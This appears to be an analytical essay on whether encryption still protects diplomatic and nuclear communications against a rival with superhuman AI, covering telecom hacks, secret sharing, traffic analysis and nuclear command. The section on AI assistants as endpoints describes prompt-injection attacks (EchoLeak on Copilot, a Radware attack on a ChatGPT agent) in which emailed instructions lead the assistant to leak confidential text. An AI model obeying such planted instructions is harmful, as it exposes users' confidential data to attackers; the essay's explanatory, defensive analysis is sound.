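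Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the US government was warned in about 2022 that weaknesses in the country's phone networks were "perilous". Cleanup is also slow. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that a congressional inquiry found three Chinese state-owned firms still had equipment or connections in American networks. One of those networks lay on the route to Salt Typhoon's servers.

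A superhuman AI could have run such a campaign against far more companies at once and listened to every call it recorded. But the defenders had physical access to their equipment, an advantage that an attacker's intelligence doesn't remove. When T-Mobile found the hackers in its network in 2024, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the cable to the infected system.

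End-to-end encryption also stops this kind of interception, because only the two phones can decrypt what they send each other. US officials began recommending it to the public within weeks of confirming the attack. A government that requires messaging apps to build in access for its police would create the same weakness in those apps.

### AI assistants as endpoints

An AI assistant must be able to read an official's messages to summarise them, so the assistant and the servers it runs on become additional endpoints. Governments are adopting such tools quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offered Google's Gemini to about three million staff for unclassified work.

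In June 2025, the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack on the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's email and files. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asks Copilot about a related subject, it retrieves that email together with confidential ones, follows the instructions, and puts confidential text into the web address of an image. The recipient's computer sends that text to the attacker when it fetches the image. The recipient doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

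That September another company, Radware, demonstrated a similar attack on a ChatGPT research agent with access to a Gmail account. The stolen text was sent from OpenAI's servers, so a ministry monitoring its own network would not have seen it leave. Programming errors can expose messages too. Early in 2026, one let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential, despite rules that should have prevented it.

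These attacks work because a language model receives its user's request and the text of the email as a single stream of words. Training makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the email, but nobody can prove that the model never will. A rival could test millions of wordings on its own copy of the assistant and send only the one that worked, so the ministry would see no failed attempts. The safest assistant for the embassy would run on an isolated computer, read nothing from outside and have no way to send anything out, but it would also be much less useful.

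### Work that still needs a person

A rival can scale up network attacks by running more copies of an AI, but it still needs people to open a safe or replace a chip. In 1984 the NSA shipped 11 tons of equipment home from the US embassy in Moscow, X-rayed it, and found Soviet bugs in 16 electric typewriters used by American diplomats. Some of the bugs had been transmitting what people typed since 1976, so the Soviets had captured the plaintext before anyone encrypted it. They needed engineers who could hide a device inside a metal bar and people who could get at the typewriters. An AI might design a better device, but it could not replace the people with access.

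An AI could, however, hire people. Since 2022 Russian intelligence services have used the messaging app Telegram to recruit strangers across Europe to photograph military sites or start fires, often for small sums and without meeting them. A superhuman AI could recruit many more and manage each one closely. But police have caught many of these amateurs, and none of them could simply walk into a cipher room. Robots may eventually do some of this work, though a robot in an embassy would also attract attention. The rival would do better to persuade someone who already has access.

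### Defences and what they cost

A hardware security module is a device that encrypts or signs data without releasing the key. If Microsoft had kept its signing key in a module that blocked export, the hackers could not have copied it. They would have had to break in and send the device each token they wanted it to sign, leaving more evidence each time. The larger modules cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a ministry needs at least two in case one fails, which means copying the key between them under guard. A module doesn't stop an intruder who controls the computer attached to it from using it to decrypt cables. Its supplier could also rig it, as Crypto AG did with cipher machines it sold to governments.

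Two-person control means no one can reach a key alone. For example, a safe might have two locks, with a different clerk holding the combination to each. This would have made Walker's photography much harder, unless the other clerk was his accomplice Whitworth. Keeping one clerk on duty around the clock takes about five people, so two-person control takes about ten, which is more than many embassies can spare. The Navy chose cheaper measures at first. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* mentions cutting the number of people with access to secrets and checking briefcases at random.

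A ministry can also split a key so that no single holder knows any of it. Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. To let any two of three officials recover a key, the ministry picks a straight line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and gives each official a different point elsewhere on the line. Two officials can work out the line, and therefore the key, from their points, but one official can't because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

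In practice the arithmetic uses remainders, which keeps the numbers small and makes the secrecy exact. Let the key be 58 and the random slope 71, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Official | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58 + 71 = 129 | 32 |
| B | 58 + 2 × 71 = 200 | 6 |
| C | 58 + 3 × 71 = 271 | 77 |

Suppose A and C meet. Their shares differ by 45, which must be twice the slope. Because 45 is odd, they add 97 to get 142, then halve that to get a slope of 71. Subtracting 71 from A's share gives −39, and adding 97 gives the key, 58.

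A rival that has only B's share learns nothing about the key, however intelligent it is. If the key were 10, a slope of 95 would also give B a 6, since 10 + 2 × 95 is 200, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 97. Every possible key from 0 to 96 fits B's share with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. The one-time pad is secure for the same reason. A real 256-bit key is split the same way, using a much larger prime than 97, and each share is about as long as the key.

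The protection then depends on people. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of betraying their share in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three do so is about 0.7%, compared with 5% if one official held the whole key. If a superhuman AI raised each official's chance to 30% by finding the right bribe or threat, the chance that at least two would betray their shares would be 22%. At 50%, splitting the key would be no safer than trusting one official with it. Requiring all three shares would lower the risk further, but the key would then be lost if any one share was lost.

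To use the key, the officials also have to combine their shares on one computer, where malware could copy the full key. For signatures, they can avoid this with threshold signing, in which each official's device does part of the calculation and the full key never exists in one place. This suits a key that the ministry uses rarely, such as the one that signs orders to change ciphers. It doesn't suit cables, which arrive all day, because two officials can't approve each one.

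Compartments limit how much one theft exposes. A ministry can give each embassy its own keys and each negotiation its own list of readers, so that a corrupt clerk at one embassy can expose only that embassy's cables. But compartments also keep information from people who need it. After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies decided they had been sharing too little, and the State Department made many of its cables available on SIPRNet, the military's secret network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. In response, the State Department cut off SIPRNet's access to its cable database.

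## What encryption still denies a rival

Step 6 of the argument is that a rival that can't read the cables misses something worth having. Even if the first five steps hold, the host government can still record when the embassy sends cables, guess their contents from other evidence, and try to block them. The value of encryption depends on what the rival still can't learn or do.

### Impossible to read, or too expensive

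Encryption can deny a rival a message in two ways. It can make the text impossible to recover on any budget. A one-time pad does this, and so in practice does AES-256, unless someone finds a far better attack than trying every key. Encryption can also ensure that the rival could get the message only by spending more money or time, or taking more risk, than the message is worth. If breaking one key costs $100 million, nobody will do it to read an embassy's routine administrative messages.

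A rival will choose the easiest route to the text. If the cipher is unbreakable but a clerk would sell the cable for $50,000, the ministry is protected only by that price and the chance that the clerk reports the offer. Most state channels therefore make reading messages expensive or risky, but not impossible, even if the cipher itself can't be broken.

### From bulk reading to targeted intrusion

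Documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 showed how easily an agency could read unencrypted traffic. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, 2015) lists a British system that apparently had access to about 1,500 major cables and an American one that searched tens of terabytes a day. Once a tap is in place, reading one more person's messages takes almost no extra effort.

That November, Schneier urged the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, to make eavesdropping so expensive that the NSA would have to choose targets instead of collecting everything. The IETF took a similar position in Farrell and Tschofenig (2014), *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*. It accepted that better standards can't prevent surveillance, but said they can raise its cost, force hidden methods into the open and make detection more likely. Breaking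 into an endpoint costs more than tapping a cable and risks discovery. It also yields less data, as Gladman (2013) noted in *Bruce Schneier has gotten seriously spooked*.

One comparison suggests that encryption had this effect. *RSAC*, a report of another Schneier talk, says the NSA collected ten times as much data from Yahoo as from Google, although Google had many more users. Only Google encrypted its connections by default at the time. The agency may have had other reasons to collect more from Yahoo, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss when Yahoo had far fewer users.

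Forward secrecy, which uses a new key for every session, also pushes a spy towards riskier kinds of theft. According to Barnes, a spy who wants one long-lived key may need to contact an accomplice only once. A spy who needs every session's key has to keep coming back or alter the software, and one who copies the messages themselves has to move far more data.

### Whether the difference survives cheap intrusions

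These arguments assumed that each intrusion required skilled people. An AI could make intrusions much cheaper, but the rival would still have to consider the risk of being caught.

Let N be the number of targets, c the cost of each intrusion, p the chance that the defender detects it, and L the rival's loss if that happens. The loss includes the software flaw it used, its access to other targets and any diplomatic retaliation. The expected cost of the campaign is

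N(c + pL),

and a target is worth attacking if its messages are worth more than c + pL.

In this invented example, a government has 100 officials whose messages are worth $10 million per official to the rival, 900 whose messages are worth $1.5 million per official, and 9,000 whose messages are worth $50,000 per official. Each detection costs the rival $50 million.

| | c | p | c + pL | Officials worth attacking | Expected detections |
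|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human hackers | $1 million | 2% | $2 million | 100 | 2 |
| AI makes intrusions cheaper | $1,000 | 2% | $1.001 million | 1,000 | 20 |
| AI also makes them stealthier | $1,000 | 0.02% | $11,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Defender's AI detects more | $1,000 | 10% | $5.001 million | 100 | 10 |

In the second row, intrusions become a thousand times cheaper, but the total cost per target only halves because the risk of detection is unchanged. In the third row, the rival can afford to attack everyone, and there is almost no difference between bulk and targeted spying. The result depends mainly on p, and no government publishes how many intrusions it misses.

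AI may also reduce L. A hacking team that loses its only good flaw loses months of work, but an AI may find another the next day. AI can't do much about expelled diplomats or a victim that replaces all its equipment. The table also treats each detection as a separate event, but if the rival used the same flaw against all 10,000 officials in the third row, there would be an 86% chance of at least one detection, which could expose the whole campaign.

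The difference between bulk and targeted spying is most likely to persist for isolated devices. The rival usually needs a person to reach a cipher machine that has no ordinary network connection, so c stays high no matter how easy hacking becomes. Officials' phones lack this protection because they are connected to ordinary networks.

### Traffic analysis

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from who contacts whom, when and how much, without reading the messages. *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, a declassified NSA history, describes how France used it at the start of the First World War. German radio stations identified themselves by call signs, short groups of letters. The French recorded which stations exchanged messages and how loud each one sounded. They assumed a station that always wrote to the same correspondents served a higher headquarters. Cavalry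 divisions in the same group had call signs beginning with the same letter, which helped the French identify four main German groups, in Belgium, Luxembourg, the Woëvre and Lorraine. Unencrypted German messages later confirmed this.

In 1918 the Germans used a difficult new cipher, ADFGVX, for orders to advance. The Allies couldn't always break it in time, but the number of messages rose noticeably several days before an operation, so they could predict roughly when some offensives would begin.

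A better test of the method came in 1933, when US Navy lieutenant Joseph Wenger studied the Japanese fleet's manoeuvres. Station HYPO's *Traffic Analysis Part 1 of 4* (2024) recounts that he wrote a 115-page report on the forces involved, down to individual ships. Navy codebreakers needed another three years to recover enough of the Japanese code to confirm that he was essentially right.

Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the pattern of messages suggested that a force was preparing to strike, but the US Navy learned the probable date of the attack by decrypting them. Station HYPO's *Traffic Analysis Part 4 of 4* (2024) credits traffic analysis with sending American carriers towards the area days before codebreakers worked out that date.

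Traffic analysis can also mislead. NSA's *Jutland Memoir* blames part of Britain's poor performance in the 1916 battle on a misunderstanding of how the German high command used its call signs. The German commander left his usual call sign with a shore station when he sailed, so the Admiralty told its own fleet that he was still in port. Station HYPO's *The History of Traffic Analysis* (2022) describes how the British fooled the Germans in 1918 by keeping up radio traffic that suggested Australian and Canadian troops were still in Flanders, while those troops moved silently to Amiens for an attack. A superhuman AI would notice more patterns than these analysts did, but a defender with its own AI could produce more convincing false ones.

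### Traffic to AI chatbots

Chatbots have created a new source of traffic to analyse. They usually send an answer in small pieces as they write it, and encryption hides each piece but not its length. If each piece were one word, "The real quota is ninety" would produce packets with lengths of 3, 4, 5, 2 and 6, each plus the same constant. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

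In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect one sensitive topic in encrypted chatbot conversations. They asked 28 chatbots 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For most of the chatbots, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means it ranked every money-laundering conversation above every unrelated one.

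They then estimated that, for 17 chatbots, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. The experiment is too small to establish that there would be no false alarms. Even if the classifier had raised none on the 11,716 ordinary questions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an observer would get two or three false alarms for each conversation about money laundering, and would still miss most of those conversations. That might be good enough for a rival that only wants to know whom to investigate.

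*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested broader questions on 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models.

| What the observer tries to identify | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is answering | 97.7% | 10% |
| Which of six kinds of request the user made | 76.7% | 16.7% |
| Which of ten tasks a team of AI agents is doing | Up to 90.7% | 10% |

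The tasks included bargaining, contract analysis and fixing software. An observer who saw the traffic of only one agent in a team still identified the task 66.5% to 78% of the time, depending on how the agents worked together. The conditions favoured the observer, because the researchers recorded traffic close to its source and the observer knew the answer was on a short list. A foreign ministry's traffic would be more varied. But a host government could collect far more traffic than the researchers did, and McDonald and Bar Or found that accuracy kept rising with more data.

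### Padding, constant-rate links and relays

Padding adds meaningless data so that messages of different lengths look more alike. After a warning from McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each piece of a chatbot's answer. In one test the padding reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, although the two researchers judged that the remaining risk was probably no longer a practical one. Injecting fake packets also helped somewhat, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

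A constant-rate link gives much stronger protection. The embassy's device sends the same number of encrypted bits every second, filling any gaps with dummy data. If the rate never depends on the messages, the host's AI cannot learn from it whether or when the embassy sent a cable, however capable it is. Constant-time code works for the same reason, since its running time does not depend on the secrets it handles.

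Sending at a constant rate is also practical for text. An embassy that exchanges 1,000 cables of 10 kilobytes a day needs an average of about 930 bits a second. A constant 10 kilobits a second could carry about ten times that traffic and would use 108 megabytes a day. For 200 embassies, the total is about 2 megabits a second, roughly one video call. The main drawback is delay, since a 10-megabyte report would take over two hours to send. The ministry also can't raise the rate in a crisis without revealing to the host that something has happened. A permanently active video link would use about 22 gigabytes a day in each direction and would soon drain an official's phone battery.

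Constant-rate links hide when people communicate but not who is at each end, which relays can hide. The cryptographer Rogaway describes a design that David Chaum published in 1981. The sender wraps a message in several layers of encryption, one for each relay. Each relay removes a layer, waits until it has collected a batch of messages, and sends them on in a different order.

Suppose each batch contains 100 messages for 100 of 10,000 possible recipients. An observer who sees an official send one message has 100 candidates for its recipient. If the official writes to the same person again, about one of the other candidates will also appear in the second batch by chance. After a third message, probably only the real recipient will remain. Users can prevent this by sending dummy messages all the time, but that uses more bandwidth, and the wait for each batch makes such relays unsuitable for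 phone calls. Relays also need many users who aren't all from one ministry, or the observer will know whose messages they carry.

### Predicting decisions without intercepting anything

Shannon's perfect secrecy means seeing the ciphertext doesn't change a rival's estimate of the message, but that estimate may already be good. If the host thinks 16 fishing quotas are equally likely, reading the ambassador's cable would give it 4 bits of information. If its AI uses catch records, ministers' speeches and past negotiations to narrow these to two equally likely quotas, the cable would give it only 1 bit. Encryption would still work perfectly but would protect much less information.

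Public data have sometimes revealed military action before governments announced it. Early on 24 February 2022, Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute in California noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps near the Russian city of Belgorod. They had already seen a radar satellite image of Russian armoured vehicles there, and concluded that the invasion of Ukraine was starting. They reached this conclusion hours before President Putin announced the invasion, but only after the army had begun to move.

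The months before the invasion are a better test of how well a decision can be predicted. Satellite images showed Russian troops gathering around Ukraine, but French military intelligence thought Russia had too much to lose for Putin to invade. American officials correctly predicted the invasion. According to later press accounts, they also had intercepted messages and human sources. One case can't settle how much those secret sources contributed, but here the images were better evidence of Russia's ability to invade than of its intention to.

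AI forecasting has improved since then. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system that came close to the average forecast of human crowds on questions about future events, and today's models are much more capable. But those questions had public answers, whereas a rival wants to know decisions that a government is hiding. A ministry could test whether an AI can deduce its secrets by giving the AI only public information from a past year and asking it to predict the contents of that year's cables. Without such results, the idea that a superhuman AI could deduce most state secrets is conjecture.

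Even an excellent forecaster could not work out some secrets. An informant's name may have left no public trace, and a government can make certain choices at random. If a navy draws a submarine's patrol area by lot from 50 equally suitable ones, a rival who studies its past patrols still has only a 1 in 50 chance of guessing the next. The choice is random, as an encryption key is, so encrypting it denies the rival as much as encryption can.

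### Nuclear orders: secret, genuine and on time

Nuclear command links need more than secrecy. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists the official American requirements that the system be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. Besides being confidential and authentic, an order must be available, meaning that it reaches the crew when they need it.

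A rival that can't read a launch order may still jam the radio, cut a cable or disable the transmitter. Cryptography can help a little against jamming. If a radio jumps between 1,000 channels in an order that only the two ends can calculate, a jammer that can't predict it needs about 1,000 times as much power to block them all. Even an AI that detects each jump instantly may jam the channel too late. If its signal has to travel 30 kilometres further than the original, it arrives a ten-thousandth of a second behind, and a fast enough radio has already changed channel. Changing channels doesn't help if the rival destroys the transmitter, so states use several independent links.

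Forgery is a separate danger. If crews accepted any order with a valid elliptic-curve signature, a rival that broke the curve could send its own orders without having read any real ones. American crews instead compare codes in an order with sealed codes they received beforehand. Breaking public-key signatures doesn't reveal those codes. The unconditional authentication tags described earlier would also work. With strict checks, however, a crew must also reject a genuine order if interference has damaged its code.

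One proposed defence against AI would make these dangers worse. Goldstein and Salib suggest that states might build systems that launch automatically unless they receive a cryptographic signal at regular intervals. A rival could cause a launch by jamming the signal or prevent retaliation by forging it. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

### What strategists say about secrecy and an AI lead

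Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment are among the main skeptics of the idea that a lead in AI would defeat a nuclear state. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said hacking was the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, perhaps by delaying orders while the attacker hunted for submarines and missile launchers. But American nuclear command has more than 150 separate systems, and some states have prepared for losing contact with their forces. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

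Winter-Levy also pointed out that an attacker would need lasting access to the network, which the defender might discover and treat as the start of a nuclear attack. In the model above, L would be enormous, so even a tiny p could deter the intrusion. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network, so it would have to build a copy. Secrecy helps the defender because the attacker can copy only what it knows about the network.

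Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. Pimpale doubts that a rival could hack early-warning systems outright, but says AI could find flaws that confuse or delay them. Pimpale sees a larger threat, which is that AI makes satellites and underwater drones cheap enough to find submarines directly, by detecting their wakes or using laser light that reaches 200 metres down. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* goes further, arguing that nuclear weapons protect a state without a comparable AI base only temporarily.

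Neither side of this debate assumes that the rival can break a cipher. Winter-Levy mentions intercepted signals as just one of many kinds of data an AI might combine to find submarines. Encryption can still make the search much harder. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, but its orders confine it to 100,000. A rival that read the orders could search with about a hundredth as many drones. If Pimpale is right about falling costs, the rival may eventually afford the full search anyway. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt it, because seawater blocks most signals, navies can use decoys, and a single missed submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.
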